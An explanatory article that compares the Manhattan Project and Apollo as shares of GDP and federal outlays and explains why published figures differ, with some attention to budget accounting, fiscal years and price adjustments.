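# The Manhattan Project, Apollo and other state megaprojects as shares of GDP and federal budgets

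## How is a state project measured against GDP and the federal budget?

State megaprojects are very large technical projects that governments fund and direct, usually over many years. The best-known American ones are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War; Apollo, which landed people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972; and the interstate highway system, which Congress began to fund on a large scale in 1956. Scientific examples include the Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA; the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Their dollar costs are not directly comparable because the economies that funded them differed so much in size. The United States produced about $226 billion of goods and services in the year to June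 1945 and about $32 trillion in the year to September 2026. Analysts therefore usually divide a project's cost by the size of the economy, or of the government budget, at the time.

These ratios also matter for current proposals that a government fund and direct an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anyone making such a proposal has to say how much money the government could commit, and for how many years. Past projects are the obvious evidence, but the same project can correctly be put at 0.5% of GDP or at 2%, depending on which cost, year and total the writer picks.

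### From appropriation to payment

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what everything produced inside the country is worth at market prices, whoever owns the businesses that produce it, according to *Gross Domestic Product*, a quarterly series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A project's "share of GDP" compares its spending with GDP, but some of that spending may not be part of GDP. Money spent on foreign equipment, for example, does not count toward US GDP. Much government spending, such as Social Security, is also not counted because it transfers income without buying output.

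Federal spending has three stages. Congress first grants budget authority, the legal permission to commit money. An agency then incurs an obligation, for example by signing a contract. Finally, the Treasury makes the payment, called an outlay. According to the White House's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* (2026), the guide to the main statistical record of the federal budget, budget authority and outlays may be identical every year for interest on the public debt. For many defense contracts and major construction programs, however, Congress appropriates a large sum at once and agencies spend it over several years. Some authority lapses unused, and some, such as standby borrowing authority, is granted with little expectation that it will be used. The White House therefore warns that budget authority, unlike outlays, cannot strictly be added across programs or years.

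Outlays are therefore the best numerator for a share of GDP, since they fall closest to the time when people and materials were at work. The government subtracts certain income, such as receipts from selling electric power, before it reports total outlays. Payment dates can also affect the totals. Because October 1, 2023 fell on a weekend, $72 billion of payments moved from fiscal year 2024 into fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Since 1992 the budget has recorded the estimated lifetime cost of a loan rather than the cash, so a change to student loan terms cut recorded outlays by $131 billion in September 2025, about 1.9% of that year's total.

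### Which twelve months?

The federal government keeps its accounts by fiscal year (FY), named for the calendar year in which it ends. FY2026 ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. Until 1976 the fiscal year ran from July to June, so the bombing of Hiroshima (August 1945) fell in FY1946 and the first Moon landing (July 1969) in FY1970. The change created a separate "transition quarter", July to September 1976, with $96.0 billion of outlays that belong to no fiscal year. Adding up a program's annual figures across 1976 without that quarter omits three months of spending.

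A project's cost should be compared with GDP over the same twelve months. Quarterly GDP figures are annual rates, so GDP for a fiscal year is the average of its four quarters. For FY1966 (July 1965 to June 1966) that average is $780.5 billion, the same figure as in the Historical Tables. For calendar 1966 it is $813.4 billion, about 4% more. FRED's series *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* divides fiscal-year outlays by calendar-year GDP, which puts federal spending in 1966 at 16.5% of GDP, compared with 17.2% when both figures cover the fiscal year.

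In wartime, the budget total can differ substantially between the fiscal and calendar year. The monthly figures in FRED's *Federal Budget Expenditures, Total for United States*, a historical series on an older accounting basis, add up to $100.4 billion for FY1945 and $90.6 billion for calendar 1945. The calendar-year total is lower because spending fell sharply once the war ended, from $9.6 billion in June 1945 to $3.5 billion in February 1946. The Historical Tables, which apply present-day budget concepts to earlier years as far as possible, put FY1945 at $92.7 billion. All three totals are defensible figures for the federal budget "in 1945", and they differ by up to 11%.

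Revisions to GDP are a smaller problem. Statisticians still revise their estimates for years long past. Govinfo's *Gross Domestic Product and Deflators Used in the Historical Tables*, in the edition that accompanied the FY2001 budget, put FY1942 GDP at $144.2 billion, and a later edition puts it at $147.7 billion. Any ratio to that year's GDP is 2.4% higher with the older figure.

Slips of this kind cannot explain why two published figures for one project differ by a factor of two. The choice of ratio can.

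### Three ratios and one invented project

Take C as a project's cost in a given fiscal year and GDP as the economy's output in that same year. Three measures follow.

Peak-year share = C ÷ GDP, both for the year in which C is largest

Cumulative share = the sum of C ÷ GDP over every year of the project

GDP-equivalent cost = cumulative share × GDP today

The peak-year share can also use total federal outlays as its denominator. The third formula works for a single year if it uses that year's share instead of the cumulative share.

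Suppose a government runs a four-year project that costs $21.5 billion. Congress grants the whole sum in the first year, the agency signs its contracts over three years, and the bills arrive over four. The numbers below are invented and are given in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,250 | |
| Total federal outlays | 200 | 220 | 240 | 250 | |
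| Project: budget authority | 21.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Project: obligations | 6.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Project: outlays | 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 21.5 |
| Project outlays ÷ GDP | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.75% | 0.40% | 1.85% |

Outlays peak in year 3, so the peak-year share is 9.0 ÷ 1,200, or 0.75% of GDP. As a share of that year's federal budget, it is 9.0 ÷ 240, or 3.75% of outlays. Over its whole life, the project used the equivalent of 1.85% of one year's GDP (the cumulative share), an average of 0.46% per year. If GDP today is $5,000 billion, the GDP-equivalent cost is $92.5 billion for the whole project and $37.5 billion for a year at peak intensity.

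Measuring the project by obligations, an earlier stage than outlays, moves the peak to year 2 and raises it to 0.90% of GDP. Measuring it by budget authority, which comes earlier still, moves the peak to year 1 and raises it to 2.15%, nearly three times the figure for outlays. The cumulative share changes much less, from 1.85% on outlays to 1.97% on obligations and 2.15% on budget authority. A peak-year share therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses, whereas a cumulative share is fairly robust, at least for a short project.

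Dividing a project's total cost by a single year's GDP badly distorts the result when the project lasts decades. The error is small over the four calm years in the example, where the result ranges from 1.72% to 2.15% depending on the year chosen. But US GDP in current dollars rose about sevenfold between FY1954 and FY1980, so a million dollars spent in FY1954 was about seven times as large a share of the economy as a million spent in FY1980, and this method counts them equally. Adding up the yearly shares of GDP avoids the problem, but it requires a cost for every year, and for some programs only totals are easy to find.

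Because GDP grows, a project's spending and its share of GDP can also peak in different years. GDP rose 10% between FY1965 and FY1966, so a project needed 10% more money just to keep the same share. Any peak figure should therefore be given with both the cost and the year.

### What inflation adjustment measures

Many popular accounts adjust an old project's cost for inflation, which gives roughly the amount of money that would have the same purchasing power today. A GDP-equivalent cost is instead the amount the country would spend now if it gave up the same share of its output.

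In the invented example, suppose that prices held steady during the four years and have tripled since. Adjusting for inflation turns $21.5 billion into $64.5 billion, less than the GDP-equivalent $92.5 billion. The difference is due to real growth, because the economy now produces more and the same share of it represents more goods and labor.

The two methods give very different results over long periods. FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, an index of the prices of everything in GDP, rises from 8.304 in 1942 to 100 in 2017, so prices rose about twelvefold. GDP in current dollars rose about 131-fold between FY1942 and FY2017. A billion dollars spent in 1942 is therefore equivalent to about $12 billion in 2017 prices, or about $131 billion as an equal share of GDP. The first figure measures how much the money bought, and the second measures how heavy a burden the country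 accepted. Neither is an estimate of what it would cost to repeat the project, since the prices of particular things, especially computers, have moved very differently from the average.

### GDP or the budget?

The figures for the ten fiscal years below are the denominators for the projects' shares. Those through FY2003 come from the Historical Tables, as reproduced in the American Presidency Project's online *Federal Budget Receipts and Outlays*.

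| Fiscal year | GDP ($ billion) | Total federal outlays ($ billion) | Outlays as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 213.8 | 91.3 | 42.7 |
| 1945 | 226.4 | 92.7 | 41.0 |
| 1946 | 228.0 | 55.2 | 24.2 |
| 1954 | 387.2 | 70.9 | 18.3 |
| 1965 | 709.3 | 118.2 | 16.7 |
| 1966 | 780.5 | 134.5 | 17.2 |
| 1967 | 836.5 | 157.5 | 18.8 |
| 1980 | 2,791.9 | 590.9 | 21.2 |
| 2003 | 11,283.8 | 2,159.9 | 19.1 |
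| 2026 | about 32,200 (calculated) | 7,395.8 | 23.0 (calculated) |

The outlays in the last row come from FRED's *Federal Net Outlays* and match the Treasury's totals in Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026): outlays of $7.40 trillion, receipts of $5.40 trillion and a deficit of $1.99 trillion. GDP for the fiscal year is the average of four quarters. The first three were $31.42 trillion, $31.87 trillion and $32.48 trillion at annual rates in the July 2026 data. For the fourth, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports current-dollar growth at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 1.5% in the quarter, which gives $32.97 trillion. The average is about $32.2 trillion, though later revisions to the earlier quarters could change it slightly. On that basis, the deficit was 6.2% of GDP. Outlays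 were 23.0%, close to the 23.1% that CBO reports for FY2025 and above the 50-year average of 21.2%.

Because the ratio of federal outlays to GDP has changed so much, projects can rank differently by share of GDP than by share of the budget. A project's share of outlays equals its share of GDP divided by that ratio, which is shown in the last column of the table. A hypothetical project that took 0.5% of GDP in FY1945 would be larger relative to the economy than one that took 0.4% in FY1966, but smaller relative to the budget, at 1.2% of outlays compared with 2.3%.

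The reversal comes entirely from the war. Between FY1940 and FY1945, federal outlays rose almost tenfold while GDP a little more than doubled, so nearly any single program was small relative to the budget. Outlays then fell by 40% in FY1946, while GDP barely changed. A project that cost the same in FY1945 and FY1946 would have kept about the same share of GDP, but its share of the budget would have risen by two-thirds. Budget shares also shifted in the 1960s, though less sharply: $1 billion was 0.85% of outlays in FY1965 and 0.63% in FY1967.

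GDP is the steadier denominator for comparisons across decades, and a project's share of GDP comes closest to measuring what the country gave up for it. Its share of total outlays indicates how much of the government's spending it absorbed, and so how much pressure it put on the rest of the budget.

That pressure also depends on which part of the budget the project competes in. Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriation acts, while mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, continues under standing laws, and interest on the debt is due regardless. A new program that relies on annual appropriations competes within the discretionary part. The Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) puts discretionary outlays at 11.5% of GDP in FY1966, about two-thirds of all federal outlays, and at an estimated 5.9%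 in FY2026, about a quarter. A project costing 0.5% of GDP in both years would have taken a smaller share of total outlays in FY2026 (2.2%, down from 2.9%) but a larger share of discretionary spending (8.4%, up from 4.3%).

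## How large was the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, led by the United States with British participation, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army Corps of Engineers ran it until the end of 1946. Its main sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium), Hanford, Washington (plutonium), and Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design).

In FY1945, its most expensive fiscal year, the Manhattan Project cost a calculated 0.38% of GDP and 0.92% of federal outlays. These shares are slightly below the 0.4% of GDP and 1% of outlays that writers usually quote for the peak year, which are probably based on spending in calendar 1944. The project's total cost through December 1946 equaled 0.99% of one year's GDP.

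### What the cost figures cover

The two commonly cited totals for the Manhattan Project's cost are $1.89 billion through December 1945 and $2.19 billion through December 1946. Both come from *The New World*, a history of the project and its aftermath by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The first is a sum of costs by site, and the second is a sum of monthly spending. The monthly figures reach $1.91 billion by the end of 1945, about 1% more than the site figures.

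Neither total is quite the cost of the wartime bombs. The project had spent $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. It spent about a fifth of the $2.19 billion after that.

Early estimates were far too low. Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) reproduces a memoir passage in which Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, recalled that in September 1942 the Army expected it to cost less than $100 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives an original estimate of about $148 million. That estimate covered only 1942 to 1944, and spending to the end of 1944 was $1.30 billion, nearly nine times as much. The report compares the estimate with the final cost of $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much, but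 that total includes spending after 1944.

By the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government science advisers who directed wartime research, had recommended a larger sum, $400 million, for an all-out effort, and President Roosevelt approved it, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. That was about 0.2% of FY1943 GDP, and the project eventually used more than four times that share.

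The totals leave out some of the cost of delivering the bombs. In a 1990s study of nuclear weapons costs, Brookings, a Washington research institute, excludes Project Silverplate from its total for the Manhattan Project. Under Silverplate, the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29 bombers, trained their crews and supported the units on the Pacific island of Tinian. Brookings estimates that this work cost $76 million in 1996 prices, or about $7 million in wartime dollars at the study's conversion rate. The figure probably does not include the purchase of the aircraft. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes $640,000 per B-29, which puts the cost of 46 at about $29 million. Together, the two items would add about 2% to the project's cost. The B-29 program as a whole was separate from the Manhattan Project and cost more, at about $3 billion.

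### Spending by fiscal year

The historian Stan Norris copied the monthly table from *The New World* into a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Adding up the months from July to June gives spending by fiscal year, which should be close to outlays because the table lists expenditures.

| Period | Project spending ($ million) | GDP ($ billion) | Federal outlays ($ billion) | Share of GDP (calculated) | Share of outlays (calculated) |
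|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY1943 | 77.1 | 184.5 | 78.6 | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| FY1944 | 730.0 | 213.8 | 91.3 | 0.34% | 0.80% |
| FY1945 | 856.9 | 226.4 | 92.7 | 0.38% | 0.92% |
| FY1946 | 356.1 | 228.0 | 55.2 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| July–December 1946 | 171.4 | 238.6 (full FY1947) | 34.5 (full FY1947) | 0.07% | 0.50% |
| Total | 2,191.5 | | | 0.99% | |

GDP for FY1943 and FY1947 is an average of two calendar years, derived from FRED's ratio of outlays to GDP. The same method matches the official figures for the three years in between to within about 0.1%. The FY1943 row includes $15.0 million recorded in August 1942, which, according to Wellerstein, covers all the government's earlier spending on fission research. Moving it to earlier years would barely change the cumulative share.

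The project was expensive for only a short time. Its spending exceeded 0.3% of GDP in two fiscal years, FY1944 and FY1945, which together accounted for 72% of the total. Monthly spending rose from $0.9 million in December 1942 to $68.0 million in November 1943. It stayed above $40 million for 27 consecutive months, from August 1943 to October 1945, then fell by more than half in November 1945. Counting only spending through August 1945 lowers the cumulative total from 0.99% to 0.80% of a year's GDP.

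The last row also shows how fast the federal budget shrank after the war. In the second half of 1946, the project spent at only 40% of its FY1945 rate. Yet it still accounted for about 1.0% of federal outlays in those six months, assuming outlays were spread evenly across FY1947, a slightly larger share than at the height of the war.

Three different ratios for the project come out near 1%. Its cumulative share of GDP is 0.99%, and its peak share of federal outlays is 0.92%. Wellerstein and Norris put its cost at a little under 1% of the total U.S. cost of the war, which was about $288 billion to $300 billion. These ratios are not interchangeable. For instance, the war lasted several years, so the project's share of the war's total cost is a poor guide to its share of any one year's budget.

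Inflation-adjusted totals vary more than the shares do because they depend on the choice of price index. The Congressional Research Service uses the GDP price index to convert $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 prices, a factor of ten. Wellerstein uses an index of production workers' pay, because most of the work was construction, and converts a smaller total of $1.89 billion to $30 billion in 2012 prices, a factor of sixteen. The same share of GDP in FY2026, 0.99%, would be about $319 billion, more than ten times either estimate.

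### Was the peak in 1944, 1945 or 1946?

The usual figures for the Manhattan Project's peak year, 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays, come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which compared the project with Apollo and federal energy research. In a note to its table, CRS gives the peak year as 1946. Brookings gives it as 1944, even though both organizations cite Hewlett and Anderson.

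The two CRS percentages rule out 1946. They imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP (0.4 ÷ 1.0), or between 33% and 47% allowing for rounding. Federal outlays were 42.7% of GDP in FY1944 and 41.0% in FY1945, but only 24.2% in FY1946, after the war had ended.

The spending data also conflict with the CRS note's date of 1946, which is almost certainly a mistake. The project would have had to spend about $912 million to reach 0.4% of GDP in FY1946, but it spent $356 million. In calendar 1946 it spent even less, $281 million, or 0.12% of GDP.

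The percentages themselves are not a mistake, though they probably combine calendar-year spending with fiscal-year GDP and outlays. Spending was 0.4% of GDP and 0.9% of outlays in FY1945, and 0.3% and 0.8% in FY1944. Neither pair matches the published one, but calendar 1944 spending of $939.4 million does, whether divided by GDP and outlays for FY1944 (0.44% and 1.03%) or FY1945 (0.41% and 1.01%). CRS describes the project as lasting five fiscal years, 1942 to 1946, but those are the calendar-year columns of the table in *The New World*. By fiscal year, the same spending runs from FY1943 to FY1947. The most likely explanation is that CRS read calendar-year totals as fiscal-year totals.

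Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked in 1944 by calendar year and in FY1945 by fiscal year, two periods that overlap by six months. The most expensive twelve months ran from April 1944 to March 1945, when the project spent $946 million, or about 0.42% of GDP. The FY1945 figures, 0.38% of GDP and 0.92% of federal spending, are the appropriate ones to compare with programs measured by fiscal year, such as Apollo.

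The peak is higher when spending is measured over shorter periods. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944. In the monthly table, only August 1944 passed that level, at $111.4 million, while July and September were both below $74 million. Annualizing August alone would give 0.60% of GDP, but such a large one-month jump may well reflect when the Army paid its bills. Wellerstein's average of $2.5 million a day for 1944 describes the pace better and agrees with the annual total.

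### Where the money went

Most of the cost came from producing the fissile material a bomb needs, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1942 no country had more than traces of it in usable form. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the fissile type, uranium-235. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so the two could be separated only by using a very small difference in mass. Each pass through the equipment separated them only slightly, so the plants had to be enormous.

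Wellerstein combines the site totals with Hewlett and Anderson's division of each one into "plant" and "operations". The figures run through December 1945.

| Site or item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Plant as share of the item's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27% | 89% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 477.6 | 25% | 63% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8% | 65% |
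| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1% | 44% |
| Oak Ridge: S-50, thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% | 73% |

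Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the project's spending went on producing fissile material. The figure depends on what counts as production. The three uranium plants and Hanford account for 74%. Adding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities, which mainly served those plants, brings the share to 82%, and adding raw materials brings it to 88%. Los Alamos, where the best-known scientists worked, accounts for 4%.

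Research was a small part of the budget, even when defined broadly. Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and the budget line for general research together cost $171 million, or 9% of the total. That is about 0.08% of one year's GDP, though the spending was spread over more than three years.

The 73% figure for plant is somewhat uncertain because Hewlett and Anderson do not define the term. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off purchases, while "operations" covers running costs such as labor and electricity. If so, it is odd that 91% of the research line counts as plant, since research budgets usually go largely on salaries. But the research line is small, and removing its plant costs from the calculation still leaves plant at 70% of the project's total cost.

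### Why it resembled a building program

The Manhattan Project's cost depended mainly on how many factories the Army decided to build at once. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making fissile material would work on a large scale, so the Army pursued several. K-25 forced uranium gas through extremely fine barriers, Y-12 separated uranium ions with powerful magnets, and Hanford made plutonium in reactors. The Army added S-50, which separated uranium between hot and cold surfaces and cost much less. It also paid for heavy water plants in case graphite, which the Hanford reactors used to slow neutrons and keep the chain reaction going, proved unsuitable.

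The rival uranium plants ended up working in sequence. According to Wellerstein, S-50 raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, K-25 raised it to 23%, and Y-12 brought it to an average of 84%. K-25 and Y-12 alone accounted for 52% of the project's cost.

Wellerstein finds that construction work on the project peaked in early 1944 and that total employment peaked that June at 125,310, about 0.2% of the US labor force. He estimates that about half a million people worked on the project before the war ended, or nearly 1% of the civilian labor force. As with spending, the cumulative figure is several times the peak, because workers came and went quickly. At Hanford, turnover among construction workers averaged 20% a month.

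The project's share of particular resources could be much larger than its share of GDP. Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labor. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity.

Running the plants cost much less than building them. Spending fell from an average of $78 million a month in 1944 to $18 million a month in the first half of 1946, although uncertainty about the project's postwar future also held down spending in 1946. An average cost per bomb is therefore misleading. Brookings divides $20 billion (in 1996 prices) by the four bombs and test devices produced by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each. Most of that money bought plants that could go on producing material for more bombs, so the next bomb would have cost far less. How much less is hard to establish because the surviving accounts do not record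 it.

Research and construction overlapped more than the accounts show. To save time, the project skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build between the laboratory and full production, and Atomic Archive describes repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting as a result. In the summer of 1944, K-25, the most expensive plant, still lacked a working barrier. Its builders were still solving a research problem at a half-billion-dollar factory, but the accounts record most of the cost as plant.

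## How large was Apollo, and why do published shares differ by a factor of two?

Writers usually put the most expensive year of Apollo, NASA's Moon program, at either about 0.4% of GDP and 2.2% of federal outlays, or about 0.8% and 4.4%. Both pairs of figures are correct, but the lower pair is for Apollo alone and the higher is for all of NASA, which also paid for space science, aeronautics and much else.

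Apollo's cost in FY1966, calculated from the fullest accounts available, was 0.43% of GDP and 2.5% of federal outlays. The program's total cost from FY1960 to FY1973 equaled about 3.2% of one year's GDP, more than three times the Manhattan Project's 0.99%.

### The cost year by year

In early 1973 NASA told Congress that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion. It gave rounded figures for the main parts of the program but none for individual years. Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, compiled annual figures in his 2019 Space Review article, *A new accounting for Apollo*. He used NASA's budget submissions to Congress for FY1961 to FY1974, each of which lists what NASA had actually obligated two fiscal years earlier.

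The detailed figures in these documents come from NASA's research and development account, which paid for the rockets, the spacecraft and mission operations. They add up to $20.6 billion, which Dreier calls the direct cost. He added $5.2 billion of indirect costs for construction, running the space centers, staff salaries and the tracking network, which brought the total to $25.8 billion. For the indirect costs, he relied on two internal reports by NASA's financial office.

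Dreier also gives a wider total of $28.0 billion for the "lunar effort", which adds $1.3 billion for Gemini, the crewed flights in Earth orbit to practice maneuvers Apollo would need, and $0.9 billion for the robotic probes that mapped the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts NASA's total spending over the same fourteen years at $49.4 billion. Apollo was therefore 52% of the agency's spending, and the lunar effort was 57%.

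The table below compares Dreier's Apollo figures with NASA's total outlays, which come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. GDP is the official fiscal-year figure for FY1965 to FY1967 and the average of two calendar years in FRED's annual series for the other years. All the shares are calculated from these figures.

| Fiscal year | Apollo obligations ($ million) | Apollo, % of GDP | Apollo, % of federal outlays | All NASA outlays ($ million) | All NASA, % of GDP | All NASA, % of federal outlays |
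|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 881 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 1,257 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 2,552 | 0.41 | 2.29 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 0.48 | 2.68 | 4,171 | 0.63 | 3.52 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 0.45 | 2.70 | 5,092 | 0.72 | 4.31 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 0.43 | 2.48 | 5,933 | 0.76 | 4.41 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 0.40 | 2.14 | 5,425 | 0.65 | 3.45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 0.33 | 1.69 | 4,722 | 0.52 | 2.65 |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 4,251 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
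| 1970 | 1,934 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 3,752 | 0.36 | 1.92 |
| 1960, 1961 and 1971–73 | 2,424 | 0.24 (sum) | | | | |
| Total, 1960–73 | 25,779 | 3.25 (sum) | | | | |

Apollo's peak year depends on the measure. Its obligations were highest in FY1967, at $3.38 billion, but its share of federal outlays was highest in FY1965 and its share of GDP in FY1964. Between FY1964 and FY1967, Apollo's obligations rose 6%, while GDP rose 27% and federal outlays 33%. The Planetary Society gives 1966 as the peak, presumably after adjusting for inflation.

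Apollo took more than 0.3% of GDP in six consecutive fiscal years, FY1963 to FY1968, compared with two for the Manhattan Project. About half of Apollo's total cost fell in the four years from FY1964 to FY1967.

These figures are obligations, whereas the Manhattan Project's are expenditures, and the difference matters somewhat at the peak. NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in FY1965 and fell by $75 million the next year, according to Apollo Explorer's online copy of *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history. But NASA spent $5.93 billion in FY1966, 15% more than Congress had appropriated for that year, because bills from earlier contracts were coming due. If Apollo's expenditures exceeded its obligations by the same proportion, they were about $3.8 billion in FY1966, or 0.49% of GDP and 2.8% of federal outlays. The same method gives 0.44% of GDP for both FY1965 and FY1967.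 This rough estimate suggests that Apollo's expenditures peaked in FY1966 at close to 0.5% of GDP, somewhat above the Manhattan Project's 0.38% in FY1945.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

Dreier's total is 1.5% higher than NASA's own, according to the published data set, the Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022). In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) says he chose a generous definition and counted a cost if it fed into the lunar effort or was likely to. He included work on the Saturn rockets that began before Apollo, along with the Defense Department's part of it in FY1960. His total for rockets is $9.4 billion, compared with NASA's $9.1 billion.

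The close match with NASA's total is only a partly independent check. One of the two internal reports behind the indirect costs is dated February 27, 1973, shortly before NASA testified to Congress in March and April, so the report and the testimony probably drew on the same accounts. The direct costs are better evidence because Dreier compiled them from fourteen separate submissions.

In the reconstruction, rockets took 36% of Apollo's total cost, spacecraft 31%, development, support and operations 12%, running the facilities and other overhead 10%, and tracking 4%. Only 7% went on constructing facilities, whereas plant was 73% of the Manhattan Project's cost. This may slightly overstate the difference, since contractors could have charged some of their own plant and tooling to the rocket and spacecraft lines. NASA committed 92% of the construction money early, between FY1962 and FY1965,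 and construction was 28% of Apollo's obligations in FY1963.

Apollo also kept much closer to its early estimate than the Manhattan Project, which had spent nearly nine times its original estimate by the end of 1944. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, an online compilation, compares NASA's final figure of $25.4 billion with the $20 billion that James Webb, the agency's administrator, had allowed for, an overrun of 27%.

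### Apollo alone or all of NASA?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the usual source for the figures that put Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP and 2.2% of federal outlays. It gives FY1966 as the peak year, and the percentages fit that date. CRS data put Apollo at $2.97 billion that year, or 2.21% of the $134.5 billion in total outlays. The same edition of the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* puts FY1966 GDP at $752.9 billion, which makes Apollo's share of GDP 0.39%. Statisticians have since raised that GDP figure by 3.7%, to $780.5 billion, which lowers the share to 0.38%.

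NASA as a whole spent $5.93 billion in FY1966, which was 4.41% of federal outlays and 0.79% of GDP on the older GDP figure, or 0.76% on the current one. Writers often give these shares, rounded to 4.4% and 0.8%, as Apollo's.

NASA's total spending of $5.93 billion is almost exactly twice CRS's $2.97 billion for Apollo, but the factor of two is a coincidence. Other NASA programs account for only about $1.84 billion of the gap, or 62%. Another $0.76 billion, or 26%, is a timing difference, because the NASA figure counts payments and the Apollo figure counts obligations. The remaining $0.37 billion, or 12%, is mostly Apollo's own indirect costs, which CRS's data left out. This breakdown uses NASA's FY1966 appropriation in place of its obligations that year.

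| What the FY1966 figure counts | $ million | % of GDP (calculated) | % of federal outlays (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs only, in CRS's data | 2,967 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Apollo with indirect costs, in Dreier's data | 3,334 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| Apollo, estimated payments | about 3,820 | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| NASA's research and development account only | about 4,500 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| All NASA, appropriation | 5,175 | 0.66 | 3.8 |
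| All NASA, outlays | 5,933 | 0.76 | 4.4 |

NASA's share of the federal budget is easily mistaken for Apollo's, which was smaller. CBS News' *Apollo 11*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the first landing, correctly reports that NASA accounted for roughly 4.4% of the federal budget and 6.6% of discretionary spending at the peak of Apollo spending in 1966. But it then compares the agency's share with that of the Manhattan Project, a single program. Apollo alone took 2.5% of federal outlays in FY1966, and a calculated 3.7% of discretionary outlays. Its share of total outlays was still well above the Manhattan Project's 0.92% in FY1945, but by a factor of less than three instead of nearly five.

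The same article quotes an explanation by Dreier that begins "if Apollo occupied 2 percent of GDP in 1965". He chose the 2% only to illustrate the method. The actual share that year was 0.45%, so quoting 2% as the real figure would overstate Apollo's share more than fourfold.

A quick calculation catches some of these mix-ups. Dividing a program's share of GDP by its share of federal outlays should give the ratio of outlays to GDP, which was 17.2% in FY1966. The figures for Apollo (0.4 ÷ 2.2) and for NASA (0.8 ÷ 4.4) both give about 18%, which is consistent with 17.2% after rounding. Combining 0.4% of GDP with 4.4% of outlays would give 9%, a level federal spending had not been near since before the Second World War. A consistent pair could still belong to either Apollo or NASA, and the reader needs the dollar figure to tell which.

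### What is wrong with the older NASA table

CRS took its Apollo costs from "Apollo Program Budget Appropriations", a table on NASA's history website that gives a total of $19.4 billion. Richard Orloff had compiled the table from an official chronology of the 1970s for a book of Apollo statistics. NASA had also published a total of $25.4 billion, but CRS noted that this figure came without any details of how NASA had arrived at it.

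Dreier advises against using the table. Its largest omission is the $5.2 billion of indirect costs, about four-fifths of the gap between $19.4 billion and $25.8 billion. The table leaves out the launch sites, the space centers and the salaries of NASA's own staff, all of which the Moon flights required.

The rest of the gap, about $1.2 billion, comes from direct costs, mostly for the early Saturn rockets. (Dreier puts the shortfall at nearly $1 billion.) The table lists no spending on the Saturn I before FY1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. In Dreier's figures, work on the Saturn rockets and their engines had cost $1.38 billion by the end of FY1963.

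Dreier also objects that the figures are not appropriations, despite the heading. Most are obligations, but those for FY1962 and FY1973 are amounts that NASA requested. *Appendix H*, a funding table from another NASA history, breaks down the $160 million for FY1962 and lists $108 million of it for orbital, biomedical and high-speed reentry tests. Dreier found no sign that NASA spent money on these tests under Apollo, and he suspects that NASA moved them into Gemini.

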